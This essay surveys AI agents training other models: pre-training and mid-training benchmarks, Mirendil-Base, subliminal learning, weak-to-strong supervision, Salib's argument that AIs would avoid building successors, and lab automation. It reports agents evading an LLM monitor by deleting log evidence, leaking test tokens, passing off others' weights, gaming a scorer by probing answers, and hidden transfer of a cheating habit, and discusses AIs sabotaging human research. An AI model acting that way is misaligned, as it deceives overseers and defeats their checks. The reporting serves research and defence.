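PreTrainBench, from December 2026, gives an agent 16 H100 chips, 24 hours and open internet access to train a model from scratch. The agent chooses the model's size, design and training data, and the finished model is tested on 22 benchmarks. The model that Gemini 4 Neon trained scored 35.6, and the one that GPT-6.2 Astra trained scored 34.7. Some human-built reference models scored higher than these two, and others scored lower. The 0.9-point gap is too small to rank the two agents confidently, given how much repeated runs of one agent varied on PostTrainBench.

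Claude Fable 5.2 did badly on PreTrainBench, which is surprising because the earlier Fable 5 came first among the 18 models that Prime Intellect tested on the NanoGPT speedrun. The difference between the tasks may explain the result. In the speedrun, Fable 5 had a working recipe to improve and almost nine days of short trials. In PreTrainBench, one long run has to fill much of a single day, so a bug or a bad estimate in the first few hours can ruin the result.

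The rough estimate below uses the compute formula to work out what the agents could train. It assumes that each chip sustains 4×10¹⁴ operations a second and that the agents use 20 training tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 16 × 24 | 384 |
| Operations | 384 × 3,600 × 4×10¹⁴ | 5.5×10²⁰ |
| Weights (N) | √(5.5×10²⁰ ÷ (6 × 20)) | 2.15 billion |
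| Tokens (D) | 20 × N | 43 billion |

Real runs are often slower than this. OpenRSI, a research community that is preparing larger tests of this kind, lists a run in which a model with 1.9 billion weights took 286 chip-hours to train on 14.8 billion tokens, or about 1.7×10¹⁴ operations a second per chip. At that speed, PreTrainBench's budget would be enough to train a model with about 1.4 billion weights on 28 billion tokens. Any chip time used for trial runs would reduce this further. The models the agents train are therefore probably about the size of the smaller ones in PostTrainBench, and no more able to replace the agents that trained them.

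A hobbyist could afford a budget like this. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes an evening project that trained a model with 3.8 billion weights on 65 billion tokens. The final run took 43 hours on eight rented B200 chips, which are newer and faster than H100s. Vergnes compares it with a version of Karpathy's nanochat that took about 33 hours on eight H100s and cost about $1,000. At that price per H100-hour, PreTrainBench's 384 chip-hours would cost about $1,450.

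The main objection to reading much into PreTrainBench's scores is that an agent with internet access could draw heavily on nanochat, as Vergnes did. The web holds complete training programs, lists of good datasets and advice on settings, often from people with similar budgets. An agent might score well by finding one of these recipes and running it competently. That takes skill, as Fable 5.2's result suggests, but it is a different skill from devising a recipe.

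### The same task without the internet

*Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, November 2026) sets agents six tasks that cover AI development from pre-training to running a cluster of chips, all without internet access. For pre-training, an agent gets four GB300 chips (newer and more powerful than the H100) for 12 hours. It starts with a basic training program and eight million web documents that it can't swap for others. The aim is to get the lowest perplexity on 4,007 documents that the agent never sees.

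Zhou and colleagues also spent 12 hours on the same chips training a model with the published recipe for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its perplexity was 14.17, and four of the 11 agents trained models with lower perplexity. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 12.77, Opus 5 12.89 and GPT-6.1 Sol 13.33. The fourth was Kimi K3 running in Anthropic's scaffold, Claude Code, with 13.60. In OpenAI's scaffold, Codex, Kimi K3 got 14.43, which was worse than the human recipe.

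The table compares the best agent's choices with the OLMo 2 recipe. The number of weights excludes the matrices that turn tokens into lists of numbers and back.

| | Opus 5.5 | OLMo 2 recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 12.77 | 14.17 |
| Weights | 0.68 billion | 1.07 billion |
| Training tokens | 21.6 billion | 31.4 billion |
| Operations | 1.2×10²⁰ | 2.4×10²⁰ |
| Optimizer | Muon | AdamW |
| Share of the run spent lowering the learning rate | 40% | 1.3% |

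The human-built software did twice as much arithmetic in the same 12 hours, but Opus 5.5 won because it used the arithmetic better. It measured the speed of the chips, chose a model size to match, and had its main run under way after 44 minutes. It also set the learning rate by elapsed time, so that it would reach zero just before the deadline. The model fees came to $44.70.

This is a good result, but beating the published OLMo 2 recipe is easier than beating a person who had the same time to adapt it. The recipe was designed for training on trillions of tokens, and lowering the learning rate over only the last 1.3% of a run makes little sense when the run lasts half a day. An engineer with 12 hours and the same goal would probably have changed that setting, as the agents did.

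The winning recipe used only existing techniques. Muon came from the speedrun, lowering the learning rate gradually is standard practice, and every agent chose an ordinary dense transformer, in which each token passes through the whole network. The differences between agents came mostly from engineering. Five agents got compilation working, which merges many small operations into a few fast ones. Their chips ran at about 800 to 920 trillion operations a second, compared with about 310 to 510 trillion for the others. Those five runs also had the five best perplexities. One agent, MiniMax M3 in Codex, got no score because it never saved a copy of its model.

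### Choosing what to train on

Zhou and colleagues fixed the data in that task, whereas the agents in PreTrainBench choose their own. Another task in Singularity-Bench is a better guide to how well agents choose data. It covers mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training in which a base model continues to learn from more carefully selected text. The agent receives a one-billion-weight Llama model and about 700 billion tokens of web text, code, maths and worked reasoning, far more than it can use in 12 hours. Every resulting model then goes through the same five hours of reinforcement learning. The score is the model's average on three tests of maths, programming and science, and the agent doesn't know which tests they are.

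| Mid-training | Average score after reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5 |
| Equal shares of all 15 datasets | 11.7 |
| PRISM, a mixture from human researchers | 17.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol's choice | 17.8 |
| Opus 5's choice | 20.1 |
| Opus 5.5's choice | 31.9 |

Opus 5.5 beat PRISM by a wide margin, but the leads of Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were small enough to be noise. Five of the 11 agents did worse than the equal mixture, which required no judgment, and four of those five also did worse than no mid-training.

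Opus 5.5 took 97% of its tokens from examples of step-by-step reasoning, while more than half of PRISM's tokens come from raw web pages and code. Much of the gain came from teaching the model to finish its reasoning within the length limit and to answer in the expected form. In its own trials, for example, Opus 5.5 noticed that the model wrote whole programs where a test would require a single function, and it added practice problems of the right kind. The agent had found a fault in its model, worked out the cause and corrected the data, which is a large part of what people do when they choose training data. The models still did no better than chance on the science test.

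### Recipe search and invention

Cutting off the internet doesn't settle the objection about existing recipes, because a model can remember them from its training. Opus 5.5 used Muon without having to look it up. *InferenceBench* (Yeon and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well agents can make a language model run faster, raises the same problem with earlier benchmarks. If a benchmark prescribes the workflow or leaves the agent few choices, a strong result may come from a memorized recipe. PreTrainBench leaves the agent plenty of choices, but this only gives it more memorized recipes to pick from.

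A better test would run the best public recipe unchanged on the same chips, so that the agent gets credit only for what it adds. It would also give experienced engineers the same one-day limit and internet access. To test for invention, it would need to compare the agent's results with those of a method the agent doesn't already know, as Owen and Bye did with SDPO. The agents they tested fell far short of SDPO, and it would be surprising if the same models were much more inventive in pre-training, where each experiment takes longer.

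An agent that uses public methods well can train a successor, but the successor will probably be less capable than the model the agent runs on, even with the same chips and data, because the leading companies keep their best methods secret. To catch up, the agent would have to rediscover those methods, or its owner would have to share them.

A model that an agent claims to have trained from scratch may not really have been. Zhou and colleagues had several AI models plan ways to cheat at their tasks and told another to carry out the plans. In one attack, the agent used its only open connection, to its own model provider, to have a stronger model write training text. It then deleted the evidence from its log, and a language model checking the run for violations failed to detect this. Another attack got an excellent perplexity by giving the model the tokens it was supposed to predict. Zhou and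 colleagues stopped all the attacks they tried by filtering the agent's calls to models, running its code with fewer privileges and keeping a log that it could not edit.

Those agents were told to cheat, so their attacks don't show how often an agent would cheat unprompted. But the attacks reveal many ways to cheat even when an agent has only one outside connection. An agent with full internet access could download someone else's weights, train them for a few more hours and present the result as its own, much as Kimi K2.5 once did in PostTrainBench.

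### Mirendil-Base

Mirendil is well funded, though far smaller than the leading AI companies. Two former Anthropic researchers founded it, and it raised $200 million at a valuation of $1 billion, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Anthropic researchers raise $200M for self-improving AI* (2026). On October 22, 2026, it announced Mirendil-Base, a base model for programming. The company says that the project took one researcher, three and a half months and less than $10 million, and that agents wrote more than 99% of the code.

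DoNews' *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026) reports that the project began with no existing code of its own and no ready-made pre-training framework. The agents built the training infrastructure, network design, training algorithms and data pipeline on top of general libraries such as PyTorch, using some popular open-source projects as examples. They also ran the experiments and tracked down errors. The researcher decided what to try and which results to trust, and stepped in when necessary.

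Mirendil-Base was trained entirely on public data, including code from GitHub, web pages and open datasets. Mirendil bought no data and used no synthetic text or distillation. This differs from STaR and R-Zero, in which a model wrote its successor's training data. The AI's contribution to Mirendil-Base was to devise the training recipe and carry it out.

The 99% figure measures who wrote the code, which is weak evidence of who made the decisions. If the researcher looks at two small experiments and tells the agents in one sentence to drop a network design, that adds nothing to the human share of the code, but it may affect the final model more than ten thousand lines of data-cleaning scripts. Mirendil itself says that the bottleneck has moved from team size to compute, data and the judgment of whoever directs the agents. A record of how often the researcher overruled the agents, and about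 what, would be much better evidence of how far the agents could have got alone.

The researcher wasn't a typical engineer either. Mirendil's staff of about 20 came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and co-founder Harsh Mehta had built the first version of Anthropic's internal platform for automated AI research. The company also markets the idea that small teams can train their own models, so it has a reason to emphasize how little work humans did.

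The cost is believable. DoNews says the $10 million covers the agents' model fees, data processing and all the research experiments, although it is less clear whether it covers the final training run. Another company, Magic, reports similar prices in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), where a run of about 10²⁴ operations costs around $4 million. At that rate, $10 million buys 2.5×10²⁴ operations, enough to train a model with 100 billion weights on about four trillion tokens. That is an upper limit, because some of the money went on experiments, but it is about 4,500 times PreTrainBench's budget. Magic credits its low costs to years of work on more efficient algorithms, so cheap pre-training on this scale isn't in itself a sign that agents did something new.

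### How well Mirendil-Base predicts code

Mirendil measured Mirendil-Base's loss on code from seven outside repositories that the model had not trained on. *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队* (杨, 2026) reports that the model came second, behind Kimi K3 and ahead of GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base and Nemotron-550B-Base. Mirendil-Base's loss was 0.222, 15% higher than Kimi K3's 0.193.

This is a sensible way to compare base models, and OpenAI uses much the same measure. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes figures OpenAI published for its base models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, on code held back from training. Comparing models from different companies takes more care, because they split text into tokens differently and their losses per token aren't directly comparable. Magic avoids this problem by measuring the loss per byte of text.

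Mirendil's ranking overstates its model's relative performance in one way and probably in two. Post-training usually makes a model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. DoNews points out that Kimi K3 had a lower loss than Mirendil-Base even after post-training, so its real lead is larger than the scores suggest. GLM-5.3 isn't labelled as a base model either, so part of Mirendil-Base's advantage over it may come from the same effect. Mirendil-Base also specializes in code, which gives it the same kind of advantage that PostTrainBench's specialized models had over Google's general assistant.

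Even so, a model that one person and a group of agents built in a few months predicts unfamiliar code better than base models from DeepSeek and Nvidia.

Predicting code well is useful preparation for writing it, but a base model can't plan a project, run experiments or repair its own mistakes. Mirendil had only started post-training when it announced the model, so the comparison couldn't show whether the finished version would program as well as the agents that built it. The company wants its own models to do part of the work on the next one, which would test whether this successor can take over from those agents. It says the project is not yet fully autonomous self-improvement.

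Two larger models were also in training. Mirendil-Base-Large, with 500 billion to 2 trillion weights, was 80% complete, and Mirendil-Base-XL, with 2 to 10 trillion, was 19% complete. XL had already nearly matched Large's score, which suggests that the recipe also works at larger sizes.

### Why the large run had a director

In PreTrainBench and Singularity-Bench, nobody corrects an agent's mistakes, but a mistake wastes at most a day and roughly a thousand dollars. A similar mistake at Mirendil could have wasted weeks and millions of dollars, which is a good reason to have a person approve the big decisions even if the agents would usually get them right.

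Large runs also require researchers to judge which results from small models will carry over, a skill that one-day tests hardly test. Researchers rely on small models because nobody can afford to try every idea at full size. Some results don't carry over, as with the variant of Muon that made nanochat worse. An agent in PreTrainBench can run its trials at almost the same scale as its final training run, and it sees the result within hours. Mirendil's researcher had to decide which small-scale results to trust for a model with at least 100 billion weights. The project's outcome suggests that those decisions were good, but it doesn't show whether the agents would have made them too.

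OpenRSI's planned pre-training task comes closer to testing this. Agents will design an optimizer for models of six sizes, from 550 million to 2.5 billion weights. Each run will have a budget of 18,432 H100-hours, 48 times PreTrainBench's.

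## What a successor inherits from the model that trains it

Mirendil-Base inherited little from the agents that built it, because it could pick up their skills and habits only from AI-written text already in its public training data. A fine-tuned successor inherits far more because it starts as a copy of an earlier model. Neither kind of successor receives the earlier model's conversations, notes or instructions unless somebody adds them to the training data or the scaffold.

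Some models learn from text that another model wrote, as in STaR. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that a model trained this way can also pick up the other model's preferences, even when they appear nowhere in the text. They called this subliminal learning.

### A liking for owls, passed on in numbers

In the original experiment, as Scientific American recounts, the researchers gave a model a liking for owls and had it continue lists of whole numbers. Another model trained on those lists and then named the owl as its favourite animal. Most later experiments follow the same steps:

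1. Researchers give a model a system prompt, which is text that it reads before every conversation. The prompt tells it that it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher receives thousands of short lists, such as 192, 437, 362, 144, 711, and continues each one.
3. A program throws out any reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. Gradient descent fine-tunes a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the prompt about owls.
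5. Researchers ask the student, in many different wordings, to name its favourite animal.

The effect can be very large, but it can also depend on the system prompt. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested an open model that mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, one student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when given the system prompt used throughout its training. It did so in 13.0% without that prompt and 0.9% with a different one.

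Cloud and colleagues found that the preference passed between models with the same origin but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeated this test with two open models, Qwen and OLMo. The table shows the percentage of the time each model named the animal before and after training on the other's numbers.

| Teacher's favourite | Qwen before | Qwen after | OLMo before | OLMo after |
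|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Dog | 10.1 | 5.2 | 11.9 | 13.2 |
| Tiger | 8.4 | 2.6 | 11.3 | 6.2 |

The students showed no real sign of their teachers' preferences, and several moved the other way.

### Why shared weights matter

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarize Cloud and colleagues' explanation. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, gradient descent on the teacher's outputs tends to move the student in the direction the teacher has already moved. A made-up network with two weights, u and v, both starting at 0, shows why. When it continues a list, it outputs a number score, u + 2v. When it names an animal, it outputs an owl score, 3u + v.

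1. Training the teacher to love owls moves its weights to u = 0.2 and v = 0.1. Its owl score rises from 0 to 0.7. Its number score also rises, from 0 to 0.4, because both scores use the same weights.
2. The student starts at 0 and trains only to match the teacher's number score, so its error is −0.4.
3. The gradient is 2 × (−0.4) × 1 = −0.8 for u and 2 × (−0.4) × 2 = −1.6 for v. With a learning rate of 0.1, u becomes 0.08 and v becomes 0.16.
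4. The student's number score is now 0.08 + 0.32 = 0.4, the same as the teacher's. Its owl score is 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.4, although no training example involved owls.

A student with a different origin uses its weights differently. If its number score is 2u + v and its owl score is u − 3v, the same training gives u = 0.16 and v = 0.08. This student also matches the teacher's number score, but its owl score falls to −0.08.

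The first student's move towards the teacher doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. Multiplying its change in each weight by the teacher's change and adding the results gives 0.08 × 0.2 + 0.16 × 0.1 = 0.032. A positive total means the two sets of weights moved in broadly the same direction. In this kind of network, the total always equals twice the learning rate times the square of the gap between the two number scores, here 0.2 × 0.4², and a square can't be negative. The same holds approximately for a real network if the changes are small, so the student's weights move in the teacher's direction overall, but this doesn't guarantee that the student inherits any particular trait.

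Most of the numbers in a list do not help pass on the teacher's trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that earlier researchers traced the effect to the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Most of the effect disappears when training skips those positions.

Numbers can carry the signal even when no teacher model generated them. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) started with lists of purely random numbers, estimated which numbers would push a model towards or away from an animal such as the elephant, and left some of those that pushed it away out of training. Training on the rest changed the model's stated favourite animal. The numbers that worked best differed between models, even between those trained with the same recipe from different random starting points. This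 fits the shared-weights explanation, because a link between a number and an elephant is an accident of how one network developed.

### How robust the effect is

Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. A setting called the rank determines how many independent patterns of change those added weights can make. In their tests, the effect was strongest at middle ranks and vanished when they fine-tuned all of the model's weights instead.

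Later experiments contradict this. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) chose the best learning rate for each rank separately, and the peak in the middle disappeared. With 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student at rank 1 named the cat 87% of the time, and the effect weakened steadily at higher ranks. A student whose weights were all trained named it only 3% of the time, but they found that such students need far more data to acquire the preference. They suggest that tight limits on training favour simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's preference is a simple way to account for thousands of lists. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) produced the effect in students whose weights were all trained by implanting the preference directly in the teacher's internal calculations. When they used an ordinary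 prompt to give the teacher the preference, they saw the effect in only one of four models.

A common origin isn't always necessary either. Tang and colleagues trained many students from the Pythia family, small open models whose developers released several versions. They counted how often a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any comparison student trained on unbiased numbers did.

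| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student (%) | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same random starting weights, training text in a different order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14 | 2.5 |

Chance would explain fewer than 5% in each row, so the effect transfers between models, though it is usually tiny. Some of the largest cross-model results came after the student had trained for so long that it got worse at ordinary language.

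Tang and colleagues also had students learn from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, a richer form of distillation. A preference for bears then passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. These probabilities include those for animal names, so they can reveal the preference directly. When the researchers removed animal names from the training of one such pair, almost none of the preference passed.

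### Skills and bad habits

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested traits that would matter far more in a successor than a favourite animal. In every test, the teacher and student came from the same model.

A successor can inherit a skill from the model that trains it, even from data that seems unrelated to that skill. In one experiment, researchers trained a teacher model to count how often a letter occurs in a string of words, had it answer 11,000 everyday requests, and removed anything about letters or spelling. A student trained on those answers counted correctly 59.8% of the time, up from 27.3%, while the teacher scored 95.2%. The student learned a harder skill, predicting the outputs of a small random neural network, only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities. Training on the teacher's text alone taught it only the format of the answers.

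The other result is more worrying for a chain of successors. Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher model to cheat in a chess game it could win only by tampering, for instance by overwriting the positions of the pieces. They then had it write lists of numbers. Students trained on these lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. A filter that searches the training data for signs of cheating would find none in these lists.

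A reward-hacking model could pass the habit to successors that start from the same weights. STaR meets that condition because every round restarts from the original GPT-J, but nobody has shown that hidden traits pass through its loop. A new network with a different design is much less likely to inherit the habit. Inheritance can also be inexact. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often pick up a trait related to the teacher's, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's own trait. For example, Nief and colleagues' students often chose the wolverine when their teacher favored wolves.

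### Whether a weaker model can guide a stronger one

In all of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, the student did worse than its teacher. For models to keep improving, each successor must do better than the model that supervises it. A strong model can do this because it has already learned a great deal in pre-training, so a weak supervisor's labels may only need to specify the task. But the strong model may also learn the supervisor's mistakes.

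Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

share recovered = (strong model with weak supervision − weak model) / (strong model with correct answers − weak model)

Suppose a weak model labels 60% of a test correctly, and a strong model scores 80% after training on correct answers, a gap of 20 points. If the strong model scores 64.6% after training on the weak model's labels instead, it has recovered 4.6 points, or 0.23 of the gap. If it scores 79.4%, it has recovered 0.97 of the gap.

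*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports that Anthropic gave this problem to a team of AI agents. The weak model had half a billion weights and the strong one four billion. The main task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 0.97 within five days. The agents' work took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000, or roughly $22 an hour.

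People gave each agent a different, loosely described direction to explore. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas. The agents designed their own experiments and shared results and code. One of their methods kept only the half of the weak model's labels that best fitted how the strong model already grouped similar examples. This method alone recovered 75% of the gap.

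The comparison with the two researchers is somewhat uneven because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them adapt their methods to the test. Some tried many random starting points, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next. Others changed the answer to one question at a time and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the right answer. The best method also worked on maths and programming tasks that the agents hadn't used in their search, so the progress didn't come only from fitting one test. Another method worked on maths but failed on programming.

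Wen and colleagues then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system. The method had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the small models, but it improved Sonnet 4's score by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. It relied on the strong model's own preference between two replies to correct labels, and that preference was too weak on Anthropic's data to correct many of them. The researchers suspect that a better way of asking the model would have helped. A single attempt with one method can't settle whether the approach works at full scale. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a more encouraging result, that agents' fixes for ten kinds of misbehaviour still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had practised on.

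*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of its progress, points out that people chose the problem and the scoring. The agents were also far more capable than either model in the experiment. The project therefore shows that a strong AI can find ways for one small model to supervise another, which is easier than supervising a model stronger than itself. The measure also needs correct answers for comparison, and nobody would have those for the goals and judgment of a truly superior successor.

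### Salib's argument that an AI would hesitate

An AI with goals of its own would have a stake in this problem. The usual assumption is that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal (If Anyone Builds It, *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*). Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, disputes this in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), arguing that a more capable AI threatens its predecessor for the same reasons that it threatens people. He uses "fears" and "wants" only as shorthand for how a system that pursues goals would act.

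The argument starts with an AI that makes paper clips and is considering building a more capable AI. If it gives the new AI a different goal, such as collecting steel, the two will compete. Copying its own goal may not prevent this, because if each AI gets credit only for the clips it makes itself, the new one gains by taking the old one's metal.

The older AI might try to avoid this by tying both systems to a shared score. Salib objects that training often instils a goal that merely coincided with the score, a problem called goal misgeneralization. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were always scarce in training, so the AI learned to collect every key, and it kept doing so when half of them were useless.

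An AI rewarded for making paperclips may come to value bending wire, because that was how it earned its reward. If it trains a successor on the same reward, the successor may find that casting metal makes more clips and come to value casting. The successor scores higher, but to the older AI it wastes metal that could be bent. The older AI can't simply copy the value it places on bending into the successor, because that value is stored somewhere in billions of weights that it can't interpret.

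The outcome depends on which ability an AI gains first: seeing this danger, improving AI, or making a successor share its goals. Salib expects them to arrive in that order, since improving AI on purpose takes everything needed to see the danger and more. An AI would then see the danger before it could remove it, and would hold off on building a more capable successor. Salib predicts that progress will level off around human ability if the AIs get to decide.

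Subliminal learning weakens one step in this argument, because it lets a model pass on a preference by writing training data for a copy of itself, without being able to read its own weights. But the method is unreliable. It works best between near-identical models, usually passes on only part of the trait, and can change the trait, for example from a preference for wolves to one for wolverines. It would help least in training a much more capable successor with a new design.

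### Replies to Salib

Salib's argument requires an AI to have goals that reach far enough into the future that a successor could spoil them. It doesn't require a wish to survive, since an AI might gladly accept a replacement that shared its goals. An AI that only wants to finish today's task has no such goals, and neither does one that doesn't care whether its values last. Any AIs like these would train successors while the cautious ones waited, so even a few of them could undo the predicted levelling off.

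An AI may also proceed because it trusts its method of passing on its goals. Salib accepts that it could do so safely if the method were reliable, but the AI could be wrong about that. The agents in Epoch AI's test overstated how well their own training methods worked, which suggests they might misjudge this harder question too. Some improvements carry little risk to an AI's goals. Faster chips and better scaffolds leave the weights unchanged, and a Gödel machine would accept a rewrite only with a proof that it served the current goal. Salib concedes that better hardware is a relatively safe route, but argues that an AI running at a very different speed might develop new priorities.

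For now, the most important reply is that people tell AI systems to do this work. The agents in PostTrainBench trained models because that was their task. Salib sets aside systems that people use as tools for improving AI, because they aren't improving themselves in the relevant sense. This keeps the argument consistent but makes it a poor guide to whether AI will build better AI. GPT-4 could explain the danger in 2024, when it was weak at machine-learning research. Models have since become good at much of that research and have kept training other models on request. This is a weak test of Salib's prediction, because most of the models they trained were far too weak to threaten them.

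Fear of rivals could push even a reluctant AI to build a successor. Salib compares the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating but nobody wants to be the only one who does. All AIs are safe if they all hold back, but one that expects another to build a powerful successor has a reason to build its own first. Salib thinks AIs might cooperate better than people, because there would be few of them at first and they could show one another their code. They might also sabotage human research to stop people from building something more dangerous.

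Showing code would prove little about an AI's goals, however, if those goals are in its weights. Salib notes that the other side would have to understand what it was shown, and says this may be hard. The same difficulty stops an AI from copying its goals into a successor. An AI that could reliably read a rival's goals could probably check a successor's too, and would then have much less reason to avoid training one.

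Salib's argument is strongest for an AI that has lasting goals, understands its position and is free to refuse. For current agents, people's requests matter much more.

### Whether the successor is the same system

Some critics objected that an AI has nothing to fear from improving itself, since the result would still be itself. Peter Salib answered on the AI Alignment Forum that it makes no difference whether an AI builds a successor or modifies its own code. Either way, the new system might not share the old one's goals, and it would then want to keep its new ones.

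That seems right about what an AI with goals should care about, but it doesn't settle whether the model and its successor are the same system. The clearest evidence that a trained successor is a separate system is that the old weights still exist after the training run. A company can run both models at once, or fine-tune ten copies of the original in different ways. Those ten can't all be the original, because they differ from one another.

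Successors resemble their predecessors to varying degrees. A copy fine-tuned for a few minutes may be hard to tell from the original. A new network trained on the original's text shares some of its behaviour but none of its weights. A shared product name doesn't show how similar two models are, since companies choose names for their own reasons.

"Self-improvement" therefore describes some of these cases better than others. EURISKO changed its own rules while it ran, which is self-improvement in the ordinary sense. The term fits the Darwin Gödel Machine less well, because each agent produced a modified child and stayed in the archive unchanged. When a model trains a more capable successor, the improvement happens from one model to the next rather than within any single model.

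The process can still be recursive, as long as each model is better than the last at building the next. But an argument that an AI would want to become smarter doesn't show that it would want to train a separate, smarter system. A safety test of one model also doesn't cover its successor, which can lose good behaviors in training or pick up bad ones from data that looks harmless.

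## How far the leading labs have automated the making of their next models

The agents in PostTrainBench and PreTrainBench mostly trained models much weaker than themselves. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, a new flagship model usually surpasses the ones that helped make it, because these companies have chips, data and unpublished methods that a lone agent lacks. They also have large research staffs, which makes it hard to tell how much the older models contributed to each new one.

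All three companies published figures on this automation in 2026. Many of the figures measure things that are easy to count, such as lines of code, and on their own are weak evidence of how fast the models are improving.

### Code at Anthropic

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that, by May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The 80% figure is cautious because it includes only lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude, and the remainder includes files that ordinary programs generated. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

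As with Mirendil's 99%, a count of who wrote the code doesn't show who decided what to build. Output per engineer comes a little closer to measuring a gain in productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. (The same account elsewhere gives the baseline as 2021–2025.) Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

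When code takes little work to produce, engineers also use it for less valuable jobs. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent that long on it, so the fixes made the product more reliable but did not save the company four years of an engineer's time.

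In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams to estimate how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with working without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median estimate was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

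Claude has also become more reliable on open-ended tasks. Its success rate on the most open-ended ones reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another copy of Claude. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates this would normally take a person two or three days.

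The extra code has to be reviewed, and human reviewers became a bottleneck. Claude now also reviews every proposed change. When Anthropic tested this on past changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, which is useful but not enough to rely on alone.

### Experiments and the choice of the next step

Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

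The 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how wasteful the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world speedup. Gains are far smaller on code that experts have already tuned. AlphaEvolve's better kernel saved 1% of Gemini's training time, and Opus 4.8 made the record speedrun recipe about 1.5% faster. The comparison between the two Claude models is more informative because both started from the same code. It shows a 17-fold improvement in 11 months.

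A person still chose the goal of that test. To measure whether Claude could help choose what to do next, Anthropic picked 129 moments from real research sessions between January and March 2026 when the researcher was about to take a detour. It showed several Claude models the session up to that point and asked what they would do. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the idea from Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

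That doesn't make Mythos Preview a better judge than Anthropic's researchers, because the company deliberately picked moments when the researchers were going wrong. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If researchers went wrong in a quarter of their decisions, for example, a model with these two rates would win 0.25 × 64% + 0.75 × 20% = 31% of the time overall. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence of progress, since the selection affected both models, although with only 129 moments some of the rise could be luck.

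A model with a 31% success rate could still be a good adviser if the researcher can recognize the better suggestion, but it would be a poor replacement for the researcher. Anthropic says that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue, in both engineering and research. In its April 2026 project on weak supervisors, people still chose the problem and the scoring. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), the company's co-founder Jack Clark says that in the near future each version of Claude could build the next one without human involvement.

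### OpenAI's "research intern"

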